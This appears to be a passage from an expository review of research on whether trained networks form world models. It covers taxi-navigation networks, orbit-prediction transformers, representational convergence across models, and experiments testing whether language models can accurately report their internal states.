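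*Distinction* concerns routes that lead to different states, such as X and Y. The researchers look for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other, and compare them with the continuations that the network accepts after one route but not the other:

recall = true differences that the network also makes / all true differences

precision = differences the network makes that are true / all differences the network makes.

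The only true difference between X and Y is that "east, east, east" is allowed from X but not from Y. If the network accepts this continuation after a route to X and rejects it after a route to Y, recall and precision are both 1. If it also accepts "east, north" after the route to X but not after the route to Y, although neither state allows it, precision drops to ½. If it accepts the same continuations after both routes, recall is 0.

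### Good directions, impossible streets

The Manhattan map in the taxi data has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride is a line of text with the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker. Vafa and colleagues trained one network on the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, one on shortest routes through simulated traffic, and one on 91 million random walks.

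They also tested each network with detours. At a chosen share of turns, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, while making sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. The results were as follows, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
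|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Shortest in traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time, but it almost never recovered when detours affected one turn in ten. The random-walk network did much better but still failed the compression test for half the states.

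To see what map the random-walk network's directions implied, the researchers had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and wrote a program to draw a map from them. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when an illegal turn required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled random turns, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors weren't just occasional slips in using a correct map.

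Some networks score well on these measures. The Othello-GPT trained on random games, whose internal board earlier researchers had edited, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random play exposes a network to the full set of moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. Researchers can also use the measures on models whose activations are private. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score on such puzzles was 0.21.

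### A map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the large random-walk network from the table, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. To get one feature direction per intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. On new rides, they read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

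That alone adds little to the dispute, because Vafa and colleagues had already trained a probe that identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and argued that such diagnostics were incomplete. The new evidence comes from edits.

Suppose the taxi is at intersection X and its destination is one block east. At another intersection, T, the same destination is one block north. The researchers left the text unchanged and edited the activations at layer 11:

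x′ = x + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X,

where u_T and u_X are the features for the two intersections. If the network uses its record of the taxi's position, it should now choose north. In 200 such scenes, the edit produced the right move 93% of the time, compared with 8% for edits that used random intersections' features and 0% with no edit. The researchers had used the same 200 scenes to choose the strength of the edit, so a wider test is a better guide. Across 24,877 scenes, the average probability of the right move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. For 94% of intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes.

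The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets that connect intersections. In one test, they inserted an intersection's feature into otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's feature grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. In another, linear probes read where each legal move would lead and were right 89.2% of the time, even at starting intersections left out of the probes' training. Both results are good, though weaker than those for position. Oddly, in a smaller network, the insertion test's score fell during the later part of training while the probes' score rose. Beckmann and colleagues therefore trust the probes more, although a probe can show only that the connections are readable.

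The network stores the direction of the destination in a separate, circular feature, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18°. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of 18-to-32-block trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. The position features therefore favour legal turns, and the compass helps select among them.

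The network also tracks position mostly by updating its earlier estimates, rather than recalculating it from the whole list of moves. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information at earlier tokens cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping just the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%.

### How an accurate map leads to illegal turns

The explanation starts with superposition. The network stores 4,516 intersection features largely within 244 dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48°, far from a right angle.

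Write s for the strength of the true position signal and c for the overlap (cosine similarity) between the true feature and a wrong one. The true feature reads s and the wrong one reads cs, plus noise in each case. For the wrong intersection to come out ahead, the noise has to favour it by more than

s − cs = s(1 − c).

With an overlap of 0.4, the noise has to make up a gap of 300 when the signal is 500, but only 150 when the signal drops to 250. Typical noise in the network is around 50 on the same scale, and with thousands of features, a chance swing of 150 is far more likely than one of 300.

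The signal weakens in situations that were rare in training. A typical training ride began 9 moves from its destination, whereas the pairs in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves apart. Many of the test's taxis were therefore still far from their destination late in the ride. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from its end made up 0.1% of training-like rides and 5.4% of test rides, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. At these positions, the signal drops sharply, while noise increases with the length of the ride. Part of the drop seems to be learned, since replacing only the destination with a more distant one weakened the signal in 87% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues don't know why the network would learn this.

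When the network mistakes its position, its next turn is often still legal. Each intersection's feature raises the scores of the turns that are legal there, so the mistake does no harm if the wrong intersection allows the same turns as the true one. This is common because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, which the researchers call affordance packing (an affordance is an action that a situation allows). When they sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns, 91% of features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. A small error therefore usually leads to an intersection with similar exits, and the network can then recover the true position from its earlier estimates. An illegal turn is more likely when the wrong intersection has different exits.

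To test this account, the researchers took 400 moments when the network represented the taxi's position correctly and pushed its activations towards a particular wrong intersection. The network's next move became illegal in up to 48% of cases, and each of those moves would have been legal at the intersection they had pushed towards. Pushing in random directions caused illegal moves in at most 12% of cases. This is close to the test for misrepresentation that Millière and Buckner proposed using singular and plural verbs, because the mistake in the output matches a specific mistake in the internal state.

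Overlap doesn't account for all the errors, though. In the map-drawing test, the feature for a wrong intersection was the most active before 53% of illegal turns. In another 24%, the right intersection's feature was the most active, but those for wrong intersections gave enough support to an illegal turn. About 16% involved a separate feature that promotes stopping on long rides, and 6% were very improbable turns that random sampling happened to pick. In over half of the cases where a wrong intersection's feature was the most active, it hardly overlapped with the right one's (a median of 0.08), so the weak signal and the noise must have caused most of these errors.

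### What the behavioural scores were measuring

This account could explain the impossible streets. A network that has lost track of the taxi's position chooses turns that suit another part of the city, and the map-drawing program has to attach those turns to the taxi's true location. Vafa's control used random mislabelling, so it rules out isolated errors but not the possibility that the network has a good map and has temporarily lost track of where the taxi is.

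The low compression scores are also ambiguous. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, in the continuations. To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away.

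The scoring rule makes such a drop likely. For destinations 31 to 45 moves away, the typical continuation was 83 moves long, so 30 continuations contain about 2,500 moves. A single failed move fails the pair. If each move independently had a 1 in 2,500 chance of failing, only about 37% of pairs would pass. The score can also be too high, because a network can make the same mistakes after both routes. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40 on compression when only 1.8% of its test rides kept to real streets.

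The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. In Vafa's own checks, the random-walk network's compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.79 with a threshold of 0.01%. At 0.01%, both distinction scores were still at least 0.97. Lowering the threshold further, to 0.0001%, made compression almost perfect but reduced recall to 0.11.

### Strengthening the position signal

If weak position signals cause the errors, stronger signals should reduce them. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the taxi's true intersection to the activations at layer 11. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the detour test, with turns forced 75% of the time, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

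This repair removed about two-thirds of the routes with illegal turns, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. Some of the remaining detour failures happen because the network stops the ride in the wrong place. The researchers also took the true position from the real street map, so the network didn't have to work it out, which is the hardest part of the task. The result is evidence that the network's knowledge of legal turns works better when the position signal is strong, but it doesn't show that the network could have found the position by itself.

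### Networks that never learned the map

The reanalysis supports Vafa's verdict on the other two networks. Only 12.7% of intersections reached 90% accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on routes through traffic. Position edits produced the right move in 27% and 32% of scenes, compared with 82% to 87% in networks trained on random walks. Both networks did have a working goal compass, so a network can find the shortest route almost every time with a sense of direction and only a poor map.

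The figures of 12.7% and 17.1% partly reflect the method used to read the position. In the shortest-route network, a trained probe identified the position 92% of the time, while comparison with average activations identified it 54% of the time. But edits along the probe's directions worked even less often than edits along the averages. The position can therefore mostly be read from this network, but neither set of directions gives much control over the next turn.

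Training can also make a network use its map more reliably. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same random walks as Vafa's, but for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary network scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with random detours at three-quarters of turns. They trained another network to also predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move, which rewards it for summarising the past in one vector. This network scored 0.71 on compression and completed 95% of the routes, and the few false streets in its reconstructed map were mostly local.

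Beckmann and colleagues tested both networks and found a smaller gap between them, with compression scores of 0.52 and 0.56. Both are much narrower than the large random-walk network, and their maps were no better overall. But they lost the taxi's position at only 0.56% and 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large network, which probably explains why they did better in the detour test.

### Does an unreliable map count?

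The main argument for counting the map is that editing the network's internal position changes its next turn in the way the real streets require, which meets the causal condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Beckmann and colleagues also argue that the map meets the two conditions from the philosophical literature, that a structure corresponds to the world and that the system exploits it. A person can get lost while holding an accurate map, so getting lost doesn't show that the map is wrong. Separating errors in the map from errors in position also helps in deciding how to train the network. If it represents the streets correctly but its position poorly, more training on long rides far from the destination should help, and there is less reason to teach it the streets again.

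One objection builds on Mitchell's point that only the rest of a network can read a map inside it. The overlap between features, which contributes to many of the errors, is part of how the network stores its map. So the researchers are partly choosing where to draw the line between an "accurate map" and "faulty use of the map". If pushed far enough, this approach could defend any network by blaming its failures on faulty access to its map. But the claim about the random-walk network avoids this problem, because the same tests gave poor results on the networks trained on shortest routes.

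Another objection is that a world-model should be judged by what the whole system can do. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether training a network on directions could produce a usable map of a city. For that purpose, a map that becomes unavailable on long rides is defective, whichever part of the system causes the failure.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, apply a still stricter standard to chess. They call a network sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample disproves soundness. They trained 24 networks and tested them against programs that played legal moves chosen to provoke illegal replies. None of the networks was sound. One trained on 10 million random games chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests, but the strongest attack forced an illegal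 move in 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games looked safer without random openings, but after 60 random moves the same attack succeeded 86% of the time.

The chess errors don't seem to come from tracking the board wrongly. When one type of attack made the network trained on 10 million random games play illegal moves, 86% of those moves were also illegal on the board that a probe decoded from the network. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their networks. But their probes read only the last layer, where a network has little left to do except output a move. An earlier layer could have used the board even if the last layer doesn't. In the taxi network, for comparison, edits worked best at layer 11 of 48. Still, the chess results are a reason not to assume that the explanation for the taxi network applies to other networks.

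On the evidence so far, Vafa's group was right that all three taxi networks were fragile and that two of them lacked a good map, but probably wrong to attribute the random-walk network's failures to an incoherent map. The group doesn't appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

### From a world-model to "world modeling"

Based on the dispute, Beckmann and colleagues propose that researchers stop asking whether a network has a world-model and instead study its "world modeling", the abilities that let it represent its surroundings and act on that information. For a taxi network, these include representing the streets, tracking its position, identifying legal turns and choosing turns that lead towards the destination.

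The abilities appeared at different times in the one training run studied, which gives some support to this division. After 3,000 of 300,000 training steps, a small network could identify the exact set of legal turns at 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections met the 90% standard for position. That share reached 95% by step 30,000. A yes-or-no verdict at step 3,000 would have missed most of this difference. It would also miss that the shortest-route networks had a sense of direction but lacked a good map.

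Scoring each ability separately also makes disagreements easier to settle. Both sides can test whether the network loses its position on long rides, but whether it "has a world-model" depends on how much reliability each side demands. However, someone has to choose which abilities to score. The ones here come from a person's idea of what navigation involves, and a network could break the task down differently. Measuring them also required a complete list of intersections and streets, and nobody has a comparable list for most of what a language model writes about.

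## Testing whether networks trained on physical data learn the laws of physics

A map of Manhattan's streets has thousands of entries, but the theory behind a planet's orbit fits on one line:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the gravitational force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Physics also has an older theory that predicts the same orbits. Decades before Newton, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His laws predict orbits very well but don't apply to cannonballs or tides, which Newton's theory also covers. A network that predicts orbits could have learned Newton's theory, Kepler's or neither, and researchers can look for each.

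### Watching how a network extrapolates

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a trained network has learned a theory by observing how it learns something new. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its tendencies when guessing are its inductive bias. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its guesses should depend on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, which make up the state of the world in Newton's theory. The method is called the inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. The tests of the taxi networks instead examined finished networks on the task they had been trained for.

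In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares the simplest example to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first of five pads and calls out each move as left, right or stay. The researchers train a network to predict the next call from the previous calls alone. They then give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of calls, each paired with the label of the pad where the frog ends. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and record the network's predictions on new sequences.

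"Right" and "right, right, left" both take the frog to the second pad, so a network that tracks the frog should always give them the same label. Vafa and colleagues score how consistently the network does this (respecting state) and how readily it gives different labels to sequences that end on different pads (distinguishing state). On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every sequence the same label would score 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing it.

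Every network's top prediction for the next call was always legal. With five pads, an LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The scores were high for short rows and fell as the rows got longer. One reason may be that the three middle pads allow the same calls, so a network can predict legal calls without telling those pads apart. Consistent with this, the transformer scored lower at distinguishing pads with the same legal calls (0.63) than pads with different ones (0.71).

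The Othello results are harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT contains a representation of the board that researchers can edit. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. But random labels are an odd test for a network that stores a board square by square. Such a network would tend to give similar boards the same label, which lowers the score for distinguishing them, and all the test openings were reorderings of the same ten moves. On a more natural task, judging which colour had more discs, training on the game raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%.

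### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The data included the positions of the planets and the star but not their masses, and each coordinate was encoded as one of 7,000 tokens. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting the last position again.

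The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output forces. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all wrong. One was

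F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't even include the distance. When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look. They all came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a formula search will return a formula even if the predictions follow no law. The planets in the training data had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is a planet's mass in solar masses, the formula above gives about 0.54 for every planet, so it is effectively a constant. The network's force predictions were bad, but they may have followed no law at all rather than a different one for each sample.

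Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on a small version of the task. They received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces. Still, models of that generation could easily write out Newton's law when asked, so a model that can state a physical law may not apply it to data.

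### Getting Kepler or Newton by changing the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law and trace the failure to how it was set up. With 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, the network starts with no information about which positions are close together. A linear probe on its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler test with a single oscillating coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that

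1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the vocabulary makes the error about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. This can't be the whole explanation, though. A network that predicts positions so accurately presumably works out which ones are close together in some form, even if a linear probe on its token vectors can't read it.

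They therefore gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and its planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the token version at every training set size.

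The remaining change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. In Newton's theory two positions are enough, because for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. When the network could see two positions, linear probes read the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999, but read the shape and orientation of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. When it could see 100 positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues call these networks Newtonian and Keplerian.

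The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, probably because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Using ellipses was also valid for this data, since every orbit in it was an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to generalize better to situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

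The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has already almost computed the horizontal and vertical parts of the force. A representation of them is therefore barely "emergent", in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms. A representation of the force's overall strength is better evidence, because the strength isn't a linear function of the positions.

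Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every star the same mass. In the original data, the stars' masses varied tenfold, and a planet with a given position and velocity curves more sharply around a heavier star. Two positions therefore don't determine the next one, and the network needs at least a third to infer the mass. So the context length that produced a Newtonian network here wouldn't be enough for the original problem.

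### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it tests

The other reply questions whether the original network failed at all. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can overwrite the knowledge it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force out of the network, using 50 test sets unlike the training data:

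| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning the whole network changed the weights of the later layers by around 10% and made the planet's speed and distance from the star harder to read. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could fit such narrow data without keeping everything it had learned about orbits.

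Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to simulate supernovae poorly. Predictions from linear probes on their frozen activations had a correlation of no more than about 0.2 with the true energy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the fine-tuning itself had taught the network to predict the energy.

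The claim that the frozen network contains the inverse-square law is harder to accept. A correlation of 0.91 can't distinguish that law from similar ones. At distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.99. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave seven candidate formulas. The best was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and another was 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance. For the real orbit of Venus, the probe's correlation was only about 0.4. The results are good evidence that the activations contain information closely related to the force, but much weaker evidence for the exact law.

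One of the paper's results on fluids has a similar problem. For a turbulent gas, the method recovered the formula E ≈ 1.48P for the energy, close to the true E = 1.5P. But the pressure P was one of the network's inputs, so multiplying that input by 1.5 would have predicted the energy just as well. The control probe on the raw inputs scored badly, but it had to learn a separate weight for every point on the grid, while the probe on the activations used the same weights everywhere.

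### Readable structure and usable structure

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether learning to predict orbits helps a network learn to solve other problems in mechanics. If people will adapt the network by fine-tuning it, structure that fine-tuning erases is of little use to them. Internò and colleagues wanted to know what the network contained before anyone adapted it, and a test that changes the network is poorly suited to finding that out.

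Structure that can be read from a network may not be usable, depending on who is using it and how. Someone who needs force values can freeze the network and add a linear readout to get them. The same information may be useless to someone who fine-tunes every weight on a narrow dataset. A failure after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the structure was never there.

Neither test shows that the network itself uses the force to predict orbits, and none of the three papers edited the representation of the force to check. In principle, a researcher could strengthen the force signal during a run and see whether the predicted position moves towards the star by the extra acceleration times Δt². Until researchers edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board, it was similarly unclear whether the model used that representation to predict moves.

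### Fluids and arithmetic

In larger systems, researchers often don't know which variable to look for. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied Walrus, a network from the research group Polymathic that simulates many kinds of fluids and other continuous materials. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the network and got more than 20,000 features. They used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls, to choose which features to examine, and concentrated on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds.

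Some groups of features played similar roles in several versions of the flow, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond neatly to the components physicists usually divide a flow into. Walrus also made systematic errors, such as spreading energy too widely or concentrating it too much, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these to changes in particular features. They caution that the intermittency and the mismatch could partly come from the autoencoder or from looking at a single layer. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that Walrus lacks a coherent model of fluids, and it may have one in variables that physicists don't use.

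Mathematics also provides an exact theory to compare models against. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues searched language models' activations, rather than their answers, for the structure of operations such as addition and multiplication. The activations held a lot of correct information, including the divisors of the numbers being multiplied, and some reproduced a patch of the ordinary two-dimensional plane. But these representations tended to be local and fragile. The models had parts of the mathematical structure, much as the Othello network had many narrow rules instead of a general one.

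### Whether there is one structure to find

If the orbit network can learn either Kepler's variables or Newton's, depending on how many positions it sees, good predictors may not share a single structure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue instead that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

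Their main argument is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and that networks tend to learn simple solutions. The orbit networks aren't a direct counterexample, because each had only one task.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together represent those observations as vectors. The dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the measure of co-occurrence that explained the circle of months in word vectors. In the idealised world this measure is the same for two images as for their two descriptions, so a network trained on images and one trained on descriptions learn the same dot products. Real images and text don't match so neatly.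 A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and any description of a solar eclipse leaves something out.

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the share of these neighbours that match. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

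Later tests have mostly weakened the case. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. The correction reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the data. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall can result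 from applying the correction to the best match over all layers, so they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection of pictures to 15 million, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models might match a photo of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept their agreement as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

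Models can also have similar representations without having learned about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to one another (0.864 on CKA) than trained ones (0.612). The chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe may explain part of the 0.864, but the result is still a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of shared knowledge.

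*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to physics, covering 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model, as the hypothesis predicts. On molecules very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that held little information. By measures of overall arrangement, the models' representations were more similar for these molecules than for the familiar materials, even though their energy predictions were worse.

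## What models can report about their own internal states

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which gives them a kind of evidence that an orbit network can't provide. However, the reply may not describe what happened inside the model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with the model's own explanation. The researchers traced the calculation using attribution graphs, which record how features influence one another on a single input. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the total and one that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these determine the answer, because only one number between, say, 88 and 97 ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6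 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

The reply describes a correct way to add, but the model didn't use it, because it learned to explain sums and to do them from different examples. People have written many explanations of sums, and most mention carrying, so a model that learns to predict human text learns to mention it too. In the examples that teach it to add, any method works if it produces the right digits. No step in training compares the explanation with the activations. Fine-tuning on human preferences is unlikely to fix this, because raters can't see the activations and might well prefer the school method to an accurate account of how the model estimated the sum's rough size and worked out its last digit.

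One wrong explanation means that a fluent, plausible description is no evidence that models can describe their internal states, though it doesn't establish that they never can. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that the training data includes examples of people introspecting, which give models "a playbook" for acting as if they introspect, whether or not they do.

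### Planting a state and asking about it

If a model says it is thinking about the sea, nobody knows what the right answer was. Lindsey's solution is to put a known state into the model first. To get a direction for "bread", he records the activations just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same request with other words. He then adds this vector v to the residual stream at one layer, with a chosen strength s:

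h′ = h + s v.

Researchers tell the model that they may inject thoughts into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. They know whether they injected a concept and which one, so they can check whether the reply is correct, which they could not do by just talking with an unedited model.

Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, which rules out a model's claim that it carried the one when it actually added by another method. The description must also depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what training taught it to say. The dependence must be internal, so it doesn't count if the model infers that it is thinking about bread from its own repeated mentions of bread. Finally, the model must represent the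 fact that it has the thought, and not merely be more likely to produce the word. This last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. A stronger tendency to produce "bread" could make a model name the concept, but it wouldn't obviously make the model answer yes when asked whether a thought had been injected. He therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model reports an injection before it names the concept.

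Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, they detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The production models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is well below the 20% success rate, and a lucky guess would also have to name the right concept.

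The model often failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones dominated its reply. For example, it wrote about specks of dust instead of reporting a thought about dust. In one reply after an injection of "ocean", the model denied having any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm, so the injection had affected the text but not the model's report of its own state.

Several controls make a trivial explanation less likely. The same injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The model might have claimed a detection only to get a chance to talk about the concept, so Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. Random vectors needed much greater strength to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of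 100 trials.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 20% figure. Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best, which tends to inflate a score. All the models he tested came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure is no guide to current ones. The rate also depends on how readily a model says yes. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms, and no base model, trained only by pretraining, detected injections more often than it raised false alarms. The prompt matters too. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of the concept. Even when a model succeeds, the experiment verifies very little of what it says. It can't check, for example, a claim that the thought feels intense or out of place.

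In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injection to the model. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and an injected state could make that answer wrong.

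These experiments test reports about the content of a state, while the question about 36 + 59 is about a method. A model could be fairly good at reporting what it currently represents and still have no access to how it computes.

### A lens for what a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) first looked for the internal states that a model can put into words, then studied what else those states do. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

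Their tool, the Jacobian lens, rests on a simple measurement. Nudge one coordinate of the residual stream at some layer and see how much each coordinate of the final layer's vector changes. If a nudge of 0.01 produces a change of 0.03, the ratio is 3. The table of all these ratios is the Jacobian. A nudge at one token can also affect later tokens, through attention, so the researchers include those effects and average over positions and prompts:

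J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for all t′ ≥ t.

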